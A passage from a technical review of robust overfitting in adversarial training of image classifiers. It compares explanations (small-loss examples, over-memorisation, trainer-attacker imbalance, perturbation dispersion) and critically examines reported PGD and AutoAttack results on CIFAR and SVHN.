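A separate measurement on CIFAR-10 in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* indicates that weight perturbation does limit how closely a model fits its training data. After 200 epochs, a ResNet-18 trained with weight perturbation gave the true class an average probability of only about 0.4 on its training data, and 20% of the training examples had a loss below 0.5.

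### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD attacks and averaged five runs. These are the results for a ResNet-18 variant under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Dataset | Method | PGD-20, best → last (%) | AutoAttack, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain training (PGD-AT) | 52.29 → 44.43 | 47.99 → 42.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss scaling | 56.90 → 56.87 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
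| CIFAR-10 | Weight perturbation | 58.48 → 57.65 | 50.70 → 50.32 |
| SVHN | Plain training (PGD-AT) | 52.88 → 45.29 | 45.09 → 40.36 |
| SVHN | Loss scaling | 64.28 → 62.30 | 34.48 → 32.33 |
| SVHN | Weight perturbation | 60.34 → 57.79 | 51.90 → 49.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain training (PGD-AT) | 28.01 → 20.39 | 23.61 → 18.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss scaling | 20.09 → 18.14 | 13.41 → 11.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight perturbation | 31.27 → 30.57 | 25.66 → 25.28 |

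Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, loss scaling reduces the robust overfitting gap to 0.03 points and reaches a higher peak than plain training. Under AutoAttack, however, the final network scores 26.93%, about 15 points below a plain network that has already overfitted. The difference between the two attacks is even larger for a wide residual network on SVHN, where the final checkpoint scores 77.38% under PGD-20 and 34.21% under AutoAttack.

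On CIFAR-100, loss scaling does worse than plain training at both checkpoints, even under PGD-20. Only weight perturbation improves robustness on this dataset, although Yu and colleagues write that their methods do. Combining loss scaling with TRADES on CIFAR-10 also lowered the best PGD-20 accuracy, from 52.56% to 42.82%.

### The logit-scaling weakness

Logits are the scores a network gives the classes before it turns them into probabilities. Rescaling them changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the network's decisions, so an attacker can choose a multiplier for which PGD works well.

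Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested GAIRAT, which gives extra weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in few steps. They multiplied the logits by 10 while generating the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.76% under ordinary PGD-20 to 43.89%. The same multiplier weakened the attack on plain adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD on GAIRAT for 200 steps barely lowered its accuracy, so the usual check of adding more attack steps would not have revealed the weakness.

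Rescaling the logits can help an attacker. Suppose that a cat photograph gets a logit of 1.0 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0 for each of the eight other classes. The network is narrowly right, and "dog" is the obvious target. The probabilities are 21% for "cat", 19% for "dog" and 61% for the other eight classes together. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so "dog" gets less than a quarter of the weight on wrong classes, and PGD mostly pushes towards classes that are unlikely to overtake "cat". Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the share for "dog" to 99.9%, so PGD pushes almost entirely towards "dog".

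PGD is therefore likely to underperform when a network's logits are close together. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that reweighting methods such as GAIRAT produce such networks. They measured the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, on attacked training images. Under standard adversarial training, the images formed two clusters: easy ones with large margins and difficult ones with margins near zero. Under the reweighting methods, nearly all images clustered near zero. These methods lowered the margins of easy images without raising those of difficult ones, which made the networks more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

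Yu and colleagues cite Hitaj and colleagues to explain why loss scaling does poorly against AutoAttack. The explanation is plausible but rests on an analogy with GAIRAT, which gives more weight to hard images. Loss scaling gives more weight to small-loss images, so the two methods distort training in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues report neither logit margins for their own networks nor results from an attack that rescales the logits.

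They also say that the weakness doesn't matter, because they designed loss scaling only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. But it matters even for that purpose, because a test of the cause has to prevent the decline in a network that would otherwise be robust. Under PGD-20, loss scaling seems to do this, but most of that robustness isn't real. Under AutoAttack, the gap shrinks from 5.91 points to 1.19, but the accuracy never rises above 28.12%, and a network that never becomes very robust has less robustness to lose. Loss scaling is therefore weak evidence about small-loss examples.

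Part of the benefit in the removal experiments could also come from PGD's failures. A network that never fits an example below a loss of about 1.5 may end up with small margins too, and Yu and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for the networks they trained without small-loss examples.

### What weight perturbation adds

Weight perturbation holds up much better under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by only 0.38 points, from 50.70% to 50.32%, and the final network beats the plain one by 8.2 points. Under PGD-20 the advantage is 13.2 points, so PGD again overstates the benefit. Clean accuracy at the end of training is 84.77%, almost the same as with plain training, whereas loss scaling lowers it by about five points. Weight perturbation also works with TRADES, where it reduces the PGD-20 gap from 3.4 points to 0.3.

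This is good evidence that preventing a network from fitting its training examples too closely can preserve its robustness. It is less clear that the choice of small-loss examples is responsible for preserving robustness, since perturbing the weights on all examples also curbs robust overfitting.

A companion paper from the same year, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* by Yu, Han and colleagues, tests the choice directly. They applied the perturbation to examples in one range of losses at a time, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 5, and also tried ranges that start at 0 and end anywhere from 0.5 to 3. Perturbing the weights on small-loss examples was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while perturbing them on large-loss examples failed to stop it and lowered robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues too use the language of memorisation, concluding that training has to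 prevent the network from "memorizing these easy-to-learn adversarial examples".

The comparison is valuable because it applies the same treatment to different examples, but it doesn't completely isolate those examples. The chosen range determines the direction in which the weights shift. That shift changes the network's output on every image, and in the companion paper's algorithm the whole batch then trains at the shifted weights.

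Yu and colleagues also ran MLCAT in reverse, lowering the loss of small-loss examples. For loss scaling, they divided the loss by the factor ℓ_min/ℓ, and for weight perturbation, they shifted the weights in the opposite direction. Both changes left robust overfitting in place and made the networks less robust, which they take as support for their account. The result for loss scaling is harder to reconcile with the removal experiments. For an example with a loss of 0.5, dividing by the factor cuts its influence to a third, which is part of the way to removing it. If training on small-loss examples causes robust overfitting, reducing their influence should have helped at least a little. A lower weight may only slow the fitting, whereas removal stops it at the threshold, but Yu and colleagues don't test this.

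## The case that over-confident examples are the memorised ones

Three of the researchers behind the small-loss account later described the same kind of example in terms of memorisation. In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that networks generalise worse when they suddenly become very confident about certain training images. They report this in ordinary training, in adversarial training and in the one-step training where catastrophic overfitting occurs.

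They call it over-memorisation and define it by two signs. The network's confidence in an image jumps within a short stretch of training, and it stays high even after the image is removed from the training set. (The term has another meaning in work on language models. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models whose test accuracy holds steady while they assign ever lower probability to the reference solutions.) The prefix "over" is used because memorising an example isn't always harmful. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that memorisation does not necessarily lead to overfitting.

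### Newly confident images in ordinary training

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant without attacks, on clean CIFAR-10 images, for 300 epochs, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 150. Shortly after the cut, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 suddenly rose by 20%. At about the same time, a gap of about five points opened between training and test accuracy.

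They then removed confident images from training after the cut. They used a copy of the network saved at the cut to separate images that already had a small loss from those whose loss became small only later, much as Yu and colleagues had done with transformed small-loss examples. Combining the four runs in one table gives the following gaps between training and test accuracy, in percentage points:

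| | Newly confident images kept | Newly confident images removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Originally confident images kept** | 4.84 | 4.42 |
| **Originally confident images removed** | 5.57 | 4.63 |

Removing the newly confident images narrowed the gap whether or not the originally confident ones stayed, and removing the originally confident images widened it. The effects are consistent in direction but tiny. Lin and colleagues describe the change from 4.84 to 4.63 as a 4% improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference is 0.21 percentage points, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. Their results list both figures as average test errors over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.19, so the improvement is about as large as the variation between runs. The best result, from removing only the newly confident images, amounts to 42 test images.

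The two groups also probably differ in size. An ordinary network fits most of CIFAR-10 closely before the first cut, so removing the originally confident images discards far more data. Lin and colleagues did not remove equal numbers of random images for comparison, so part of the difference between 5.57 and 4.42 could come from the amount of data removed.

### Confidence that outlasts training

The evidence for the second sign comes from tracking the loss on confident images after their removal. The loss rose by only about 0.01 on the newly confident images, enough to lower a true-class probability of 90% to about 89%, and rose more on the originally confident ones. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the network's memory of the newly confident images is unusually persistent.

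This result is surprising, because one would expect a network to forget isolated exceptions before typical images, which resemble many others still in training. It is also ambiguous, because a network that still classifies an image correctly after the image is removed from training may have memorised it, or may have learned something general that the remaining images keep reinforcing. Distinguishing the two requires training a new network without the image from the start, as Lee and colleagues did for the hardest CIFAR-10 images. Lin and colleagues did not run this test on their newly confident images.

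### Confidence with and without an attack

In adversarial training with ten-step PGD (PGD-AT), the share of attacked training images with a very small loss also jumped as robust overfitting began. The share for clean training images jumped too, although PGD-AT never trains on them. This second jump is mostly to be expected, though Lin and colleagues find it intriguing. The attacker could always leave an image unchanged, so a successful attack yields a loss at least as high as the clean one, and if the loss on the attacked image is below 0.2, the loss on the clean image must be too.

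A network can be confident about a clean image and still fail under attack. To see how often confidence on clean images coincides with confidence under attack, Lin and colleagues ranked the training images once by clean loss and once by adversarial loss, and cut each ranking into ten equal groups. The most confident group from each ranking had about 90% of its images in common with the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Networks trained with TRADES behaved the same way. Lin and colleagues conclude that clean loss alone can identify over-memorised images in any kind of training.

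### Distraction over-memorisation

Their remedy, distraction over-memorisation (DOM), starts at about the first learning-rate cut and acts on every image whose clean loss is below a fixed threshold. It has two versions.

**Removal** leaves the image out of the current training step. Lin and colleagues expect the loss on a normally memorised image to drift back above the threshold, at which point the network trains on it again. They expect the loss on an over-memorised image to stay below the threshold, which keeps the image out of training.

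**Repeated augmentation** distorts the image at random until its loss exceeds the threshold or a set number of attempts (two in PGD training) runs out. If every attempt fails, the method can blend the original with a distorted copy. The attack then starts from the new image. Lin and colleagues tested this with two standard sets of distortions, AugMix and RandAugment.

The thresholds stretch the idea of over-confidence a long way:

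| Training | CIFAR-10 threshold | True-class probability | CIFAR-100 threshold | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 82% | 0.45 | 64% |
| PGD, ten steps | 1.5 | 22% | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| One-step attack | 2.0 | 14% | 4.6 | 1.0% |

In ordinary training, the method acts on images the network is sure of, but in one-step training on CIFAR-100 it acts on any image for which the network does better than guessing. Calling all these images over-memorised drops most of the original definition.

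For PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DOM uses the same thresholds as Yu and colleagues' MLCAT, but applies them to clean loss instead of adversarial loss. Clean loss is normally lower, so DOM catches more images. For example, MLCAT would leave alone an image with a clean loss of 1.0 and an adversarial loss of 2.5, while the removal version of DOM would drop it. Yet adversarial training is meant for images like this, which the network has partly learned but can't yet defend against attack.

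### Removal fails under AutoAttack

These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD training at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Method | PGD-20, best → last (%) | Gap (points) | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.33 → 45.16 | 7.17 | 48.02 → 42.70 | 5.32 |
| DOM, removal | 55.48 → 52.52 | 2.96 | 42.87 → 32.90 | 9.97 |
| AugMix on all images | 52.76 → 47.71 | 5.05 | 47.91 → 44.71 | 3.20 |
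| DOM with AugMix | 53.54 → 49.31 | 4.23 | 47.98 → 45.51 | 2.47 |
| RandAugment on all images | 52.73 → 47.84 | 4.89 | 48.39 → 44.27 | 4.12 |
| DOM with RandAugment | 52.83 → 50.39 | 2.44 | 48.41 → 46.62 | 1.79 |

Removal appears to work under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack it nearly doubles the gap and leaves the final network almost ten points below one that has overfitted in the usual way. The AutoAttack gap also widened on SVHN, from 6.94 points to 10.52. It narrowed on CIFAR-100, but the final network still scored 17.59%, below the 19.81% from plain training.

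Lin and colleagues suggest that removal throws away useful information, which could explain a lower score under AutoAttack but not a higher one under PGD-20. More likely, removal produces networks on which PGD works badly, as loss scaling and GAIRAT also do. Lin and colleagues' tuning runs are consistent with this, because raising the threshold improved accuracy under PGD but made the networks more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

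The AutoAttack results for DOM's removal version bear on the small-loss account because the method is close to Yu and colleagues' removal experiments, though it selects examples by clean loss. These results suggest that much of the reduction in robust overfitting that Yu and colleagues saw under PGD may not be real.

The effect of removal also depends on the threshold. When Lin and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one that adapts to the losses in each batch, removal reduced the PGD-20 gap only from 7.17 points to 6.26.

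Repeated augmentation is the better evidence because it holds up under AutoAttack. The fair baseline applies the same distortions to every image. At the end of training, DOM scored 0.8 points higher than this baseline with AugMix and 2.35 points higher with RandAugment, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100 both advantages were below one point. DOM also differs from ordinary augmentation in when it starts and how many times it distorts an image, so the gain may not come from choosing confident images. Lin and colleagues did not give the least confident images the same treatment, which would have been the most direct check.

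### One behaviour, three kinds of overfitting

Lin and colleagues present their work as the first to explain ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting together. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) had already proposed tackling both robust and catastrophic overfitting through how training uses individual examples, though its abstract does not list ordinary overfitting among the problems.

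The three kinds of overfitting are less alike than their shared name suggests. Lin and colleagues use "ordinary overfitting" to mean the gap between training and test accuracy. Robust overfitting is defined by a late decline in test performance, which hardly occurs in ordinary training. In their baseline run on clean CIFAR-10 images, test error rose by only 0.14 points, from 4.70% at the best checkpoint to 4.84% at the last. In adversarial training, test error under PGD-20 rose by 7.17 points, about 50 times as much. If a jump in confidence after the learning-rate cut causes both increases, something else must make it so much more harmful under attack.

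DOM prevents complete collapse in most cases of catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, plain one-step training ended at 0.00% accuracy under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. With repeated augmentation, the final networks scored 41.16% (AugMix) and 42.53% (RandAugment) under AutoAttack. Removing the over-confident examples gave 47.09% under PGD-20 but only 17.10% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy dropped from 87.77% to 71.66%. On CIFAR-100, DOM with AugMix still collapsed to zero.

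More recent experiments suggest that low-confidence examples are the problem instead. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted each batch of CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence, divided it into four groups and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. The network tolerated larger attacks on the images it was most confident about, but larger attacks on those it was least confident about, most of which it got wrong, were more likely to set off catastrophic overfitting. With 32 groups instead of four, halving the budget for the lowest-confidence group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

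Zhao and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to low-confidence examples, which is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' claim. The two experiments differ, though, since one changes the strength of the attack on a group of examples and the other stops training on the group. Both experiments here also use one-step training, so neither settles which examples cause robust overfitting.

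Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, repeats the argument almost word for word, with the same figures and no new experiments on robust overfitting. Its conclusion goes a little further, presenting over-memorisation as a basis for "universal strategies" against all three kinds of overfitting. But another chapter gives catastrophic overfitting its own trigger. The network's early layers develop "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the one-step attack used in training without making the network robust in general. As evidence, Lin deleted the largest 10% of the weights in those layers, which cut accuracy under the one-step attack by 22% and restored a little accuracy under PGD (2.65%). The thesis doesn't connect the shortcuts to the newly confident images or propose a similar trigger for robust overfitting. Over-memorisation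 is therefore better seen as a feature the three kinds share than as their common cause.

### Why newly confident images would do harm

Supporters of the small-loss account can use this work to narrow down which images they suspect, since removing images that were easy all along made ordinary training worse. For the memorisation account, it matters that a memorised image can have a very small loss by the time it does damage. However, Lin and colleagues compared newly and originally confident images only in ordinary training. They also acknowledge having no detailed theory of the mechanism, and the thesis leaves the same question open.

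A model by Lee and colleagues offers one possible mechanism, if the newly confident images are the hard ones that networks fit late. In their model, inputs from two classes can carry three kinds of feature:

- a strong feature, which the attack can't overturn,
- many weak features, which it can,
- a "memorisation feature", which is as strong as the first kind on training inputs but weak on new ones.

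Normal inputs have the strong feature but not the memorisation feature, and hard inputs have the reverse. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard inputs ignores the weak features and weights the strong and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. With more hard inputs, the classifier relies more on the memorisation feature, which fails under attack at test time. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy then falls on both kinds of input, while clean accuracy on hard inputs rises.

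The proof has a gap in what it covers. In their formulas, n affects accuracy only through the classifier's constant term. If that term is zero, as one would expect with two symmetric classes, adding more hard inputs changes nothing. The formulas also assume that an attacker can't touch the memorisation feature of a normal input, where its value is zero. Allowing this makes the mechanism work without a constant term. If the strong feature has mean η and unit variance, robust accuracy on normal inputs becomes

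Φ(η − ε − (n/m) · ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With η = 2 and ε = 1, robust accuracy is 84% when there are no hard inputs and 69% when there is one for every two normal inputs. Clean accuracy on the normal inputs stays at 98% in both cases. The attacker gains a new direction in which to push every input, including those that the network had already learned to defend.

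This would explain why fitting a minority of images could lower robustness on the rest without lowering clean accuracy. But the model assumes that hard images have a feature that is strong in training and weak afterwards, and nobody has identified such features in the images that Lin and colleagues call over-memorised. The model also describes only the end of training, so it doesn't explain why the damage starts at the learning-rate cut.

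## The case that the perturbed data and the learned features change during training

The explanations so far attribute robust overfitting to a particular group of training images or their labels. Others attribute it to changes during training. As the network changes, the attack changes in response, and the patterns the network relies on shift with both. This section starts with the learning-rate cut because robust overfitting usually follows it, and theories about hard or small-loss examples do little to explain why the cut matters so much.

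### A contest between network and attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, who lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, and an attacker, who raises it by changing the images. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a ResNet-18 variant, neither gained an advantage while the learning rate stayed at 0.1, and no robust overfitting appeared in 1,000 epochs. Robust overfitting began as soon as they cut the rate, whether early or late in training.

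Their explanation uses non-robust features. These are patterns, often fine and local, that help predict an image's class but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget.

1. Before the cut, the attacker adds dog patterns to a photograph of a cat, and the network takes it for a dog.
2. After the cut, the network adjusts its weights in smaller steps and can draw a more intricate boundary around individual training images. It now fits the attacked photograph as a cat, and so learns to treat those dog patterns as evidence for "cat".
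3. At test time, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog. Before the cut, it had to add patterns from some other class. Now it can also succeed by adding more dog patterns, which are easier to find from a dog photograph.

Wang and colleagues object to theories borrowed from ordinary training, such as the memorisation of random labels, because ordinary training hardly overfits. They attribute the difference to the attacker, which is absent from ordinary training and can add dog patterns to photographs of cats.

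The learning-rate cut can't be strictly necessary, because Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust test error rise at a constant learning rate of 0.1 in their medium-sized and larger networks. A larger network might outpace the attacker without a cut, but the game account can't be used to predict how large it must be.

### Testing the game account

Wang and colleagues first tested whether attacks add features of the wrong class to images. They attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with a budget of 16/255, using a network saved at epoch 60, and kept the images that the network then misclassified. They replaced each label with the network's wrong answer, so if the network classified an attacked image of a dog as a cat, the new label was "cat". They then used ordinary training on these relabelled images, starting from the same saved network, and reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images with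 their true labels. With random labels, accuracy was only about 10%. The perturbations therefore seem to contain patterns that also help to classify clean images.

They then showed similar attacked images from epoch 60, with their true labels, to networks from epoch 150 onwards. Without a learning-rate cut, these networks got fewer than 25% right. With a cut, they got most of them right, but this ability didn't carry over to test images. After the cut, then, the network fits old attacks as well as current ones, but it could have memorised each image as a whole, so the result doesn't show that it has attached the planted patterns to the wrong class.

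In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues shifted each training image by up to 4/255 in the direction that lowers its adversarial loss, which strengthens the non-robust features of its own class. They then continued adversarial training from epoch 100 for ten epochs. Larger shifts lowered robust test accuracy more, but the drop was much smaller when they kept the learning rate unchanged. This is evidence that the drop is not due only to a mismatch between altered training images and unaltered test images, which should do harm at either learning rate. They also compared the effect with random noise of the same size.

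The account also predicts which classes a network will confuse. If the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the learning-rate cut, it should mistake more attacked dogs for cats on the test set afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, and it grew as training continued. Errors also became more symmetric, with cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat mistakes approaching the same rate. Their measure of asymmetry fell from at least 350 before the cut to 150 or less by the end of the 200-epoch schedule. Neither pattern appeared clearly without a cut.

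These two findings are nearly the same. Suppose that before the learning rate is cut, a network misclassifies 30% of attacked cats as dogs and 10% of attacked dogs as cats. If both rates then move to 20%, dog-to-cat errors rise by ten percentage points in a pair where cat-to-dog errors had been common. Training and test mistakes followed almost the same pattern before the cut, so growing symmetry would produce the correlation whatever caused the symmetry. It could grow without planted features, because a network with a high learning rate may favour some classes at any given moment, and a lower rate may remove that bias.

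Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. They took attacked test images that fooled the overfitted network and showed them to the network from epoch 60. As robust overfitting progressed, the epoch-60 network gave the same wrong answer less often. Attacks on the overfitted network thus needed fewer of the patterns that used to indicate the wrong class, as step 3 predicts. But attacks tend to transfer less well between networks as the networks become more different, so part of this trend would probably appear anyway.

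### Cuts, budgets and what counts as balance

The game account also predicts that the severity of robust overfitting depends on the size of the learning-rate cut and the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger cuts led to steadily worse overfitting. When they varied the perturbation budget from 0 to 20/255, overfitting grew worse up to about 10/255 and then became milder. In their view, a weak attacker adds too few misleading features to do harm, while a very strong one keeps the trainer from fitting them even after the cut.

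This explains the curve better than the claim that attacks become too weak, which accounts only for the second half. But networks trained with very large budgets also reach lower robust accuracy in the first place, so their accuracy has less room to fall.

If the trainer has become too strong, either weakening it or strengthening the attacker should help. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, weakens the trainer with a smaller learning-rate cut and a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its weights. On CIFAR-10, ReBAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last, while PGD-AT's fell from 47.51% to 42.31%. The correlation between opposite mistakes also largely disappeared. Keeping the usual learning-rate cut but then raising the perturbation budget used in training to between 10/255 and 16/255 also curbed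 overfitting, though 16/255 lowered robust accuracy.

The theory is weak because it gives no independent way to measure "balance". Wang and colleagues count data augmentation, soft labels, temporal ensembling and the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT as ways of restoring it. Almost anything that makes the training set harder to fit would qualify, so the success of these methods is little evidence for the game-based explanation in particular.

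The theory also competes with the memorisation account less than its developers suggest. The network still memorises attacked images that it couldn't fit before the cut. The theory adds a reason why this should harm other images, which is that it gives the attacker new shortcuts. The theory is also compatible with the small-loss account, because an image's loss becomes small when the network starts to fit it after the cut.

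Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, track the network's weights through training to derive a bound on the gap between robust training and test performance. The bound depends on the learning rate, the curvature of the loss and the randomness of the gradients. In their analysis, weight perturbation narrows the gap by suppressing the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, although too much suppression can make training less effective. The analysis describes how the weights change, so it could hold regardless of which images cause robust overfitting.

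### From small losses to clean images

The researchers who proposed the small-loss account also moved towards an explanation based on features. Yu's thesis starts from their work on weight perturbation, where they conclude that too weak an attack helps robust overfitting develop. After the small-loss experiments, the thesis turns to the clean images from which the small-loss examples were generated.

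In a 2023 paper first released as *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu and colleagues found that removing small-loss images after epoch 100 greatly reduces robust overfitting, while removing only the perturbations does not. The two runs differ in whether the clean images are present, so Yu and colleagues conclude that these images trigger the overfitting. They got the same result on CIFAR-100, with a wide residual network, and with TRADES.

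Ordinary training uses only clean images and hardly overfits, so clean images alone can't be the cause of robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues therefore propose that adversarial perturbations make the features in clean images generalise less well.

To test this, they added an extra perturbation to the training images between epochs 50 and 100, before robust overfitting normally starts. It pointed in the opposite direction to an attack and had a budget of up to 8/255. The usual attack then started from the altered image. Robust test accuracy fell, and larger budgets made it fall further. Raising the budget gradually over the 50 epochs produced a decline that looked like robust overfitting, even though the learning rate had not yet been cut.

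Wang and colleagues had altered the training images in much the same way, but they interpreted the effect as the memorisation of non-robust features. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right. It also makes the training images steadily less like the test images, and a growing mismatch of almost any kind could lower test accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that a change in perturbations can produce an effect that resembles robust overfitting, but they don't show that such a change causes it in normal training.

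They describe the normal process as a vicious cycle. A network is more robust on its training images than on test images, partly because it memorises. When the network is robust on an image, the attacker has to disrupt robust features to raise the loss, whereas on a less robust image it mainly disrupts non-robust ones. The training images therefore receive a different kind of perturbation from the one that suits the network's performance on new images. This makes the learned features generalise less well, which widens the gap between training and test robustness, and the cycle repeats.

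This account includes memorisation among the initial causes, so it is compatible with the memorisation account. It also offers a mechanism for the small-loss account, because the small-loss images are the ones on which the network is unusually robust.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. From epoch 100 onwards, Yu and colleagues changed the perturbation budget only for images with a loss of 1.7 or less. Larger budgets led to milder overfitting, which almost vanished above about 16/255. If perturbations on these images damage the features, larger ones should do more damage. Yu and colleagues reply that larger budgets reduce robustness on the training images and so narrow the gap that drives the cycle. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because some part of it would fit whether larger budgets worsened overfitting or reduced it.

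The budget that best prevents overfitting also does not give the most robust network. With the setting used in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the gap under AutoAttack shrank from 6.08 points to 3.40, and final robust accuracy rose from 42.01% to 45.97%. Final clean accuracy fell from 84.11% to 78.04%.

### Training fresh networks on the attacked images

Neither of these theories measures how the attacked images themselves change. Tian and Mao (2023) measured this in *On Robust Overfitting* by training new networks on the images. They took the following steps at a series of checkpoints during PGD-AT.

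1. Attack every training and test image using the network saved at that checkpoint.
2. Train a new network from random weights on the attacked training images, in the ordinary way and with no further attack.
3. Measure its error on the attacked test images.

Dong, Liu and Shang had also trained networks on one fixed set of attacked images, but Tian and Mao repeated the exercise along a whole run. If the attacked images were equally hard to learn from throughout, the error in step 3 would stay level. Instead it rose sharply:

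| Dataset | Budget | Earlier checkpoint (epoch) | New network's test error (%) | Later checkpoint (epoch) | New network's test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80 | 3.6 | 120 | 23.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 80 | 19 | 120 | 48.99 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 4/255 | 20 | 21.65 | 60 | 38.52 |

(The reduced ImageNet merges some of the original classes into ten.) The rise coincided with the start of robust overfitting on all three datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust overfitting didn't occur and the new networks' error stayed low.

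The exact figures are less certain than the trend. A later version of the work, in the thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025), gives 27.68% for CIFAR-10 at epoch 120. It gives both 3.6% and 11.38% for epoch 80. It also reports 24.89% at epoch 200 and, for comparison, 4.13% for a network trained and tested on clean images.

Part of the rise in error may occur because the perturbations carry less information about the labels later in training. The attack uses the true label of each image, including test images, so a perturbation can contain information about that label. If early perturbations follow a similar pattern across a class, a new network can learn the pattern and use it on the test set. This would help explain why the error at epoch 80 was as low as 3.6%, about what a network achieves on clean photographs. Losing the pattern can't explain the whole rise,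 because the error ends far above the clean level even though the network could ignore any such pattern.

### Smaller perturbations that point in more directions

Tian and Mao attribute the growing difficulty to what they call local dispersion. Take an image x, make two copies with slightly different random noise, and attack both. Local dispersion is the average squared distance between the results:

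dispersion(x) = average of ‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖²

Q is the attack at a given checkpoint, and ρ and ρ′ are the noise added to the two copies. Dispersion is low when the attack moves both copies to nearly the same point, and a network that has learned one attacked copy will then probably handle the other. Learning one helps less with the other when the attacked copies end up further apart.

Their theorem concerns the new network's generalisation gap, the difference between its average loss on the attacked training images and on new images attacked in the same way. With probability at least 1 − τ,

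gap ≤ (2β/√m) · (√D + √d · ε) + (2B/√m) · (√(ln(1/τ)/2) + 1)

where D is the average dispersion, m the number of training images and d the number of values in each image. The constant β limits how fast the loss can change as the image changes, and B is the largest possible loss. Lower dispersion thus gives a better guarantee.

Dispersion rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and so did the new networks' error. But the theorem explains very little of the increase in error. In Tian's measurements on CIFAR-10 with the least noise, D stayed between roughly 0.12 and 0.22, so √D rose by about 0.12 at most. The term added to it, √d · ε, is fixed at 1.74. With β constant, their sum grows by about 6%, while the error grows several times over. The measured link between dispersion and difficulty is therefore much better evidence than the bound.

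Tian and Mao also found that the perturbations became shorter as training went on, even though the attacked images lay further apart, so the perturbations must have pointed in more varied directions. They report a separate measure of the angle, but the printed formula compares two attacked images rather than two perturbations, so it would largely repeat the dispersion measure. Tian and Mao suggest that the boundary between classes becomes more jagged. The best perturbation against a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, always points the same way, but near a jagged boundary a slight shift in the image can change the best direction.

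This spread of directions, or dispersion, differs from the spread of losses that Yu and colleagues describe. Dispersion describes how much the attack's direction varies across slightly different copies of one image, whereas a loss distribution describes how losses vary across images at a given moment. Every image in a training set could have the same loss and still have high dispersion.

The evidence that dispersion contributes to robust overfitting is a correlation. Tian and Mao trained networks with three levels of weight decay, and stronger decay reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error, but it may have affected the two separately. They also use "robust overfitting" for the gap between training and test performance, which can grow without a fall in test accuracy. The conference abstract of *On robust overfitting* says the experiments validate a hypothesis,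 but the hypothesis is only that robust overfitting "may be related" to the changing data.

Causation could also run the other way. Tian and Mao speculate that the boundary becomes jagged because the network has to fit, or memorise, its attacked training images. If so, dispersion is a sign of late memorisation and may then make further learning harder. They don't single out hard or small-loss images, and their measurements cover the whole test set, so the finding is compatible with either account.

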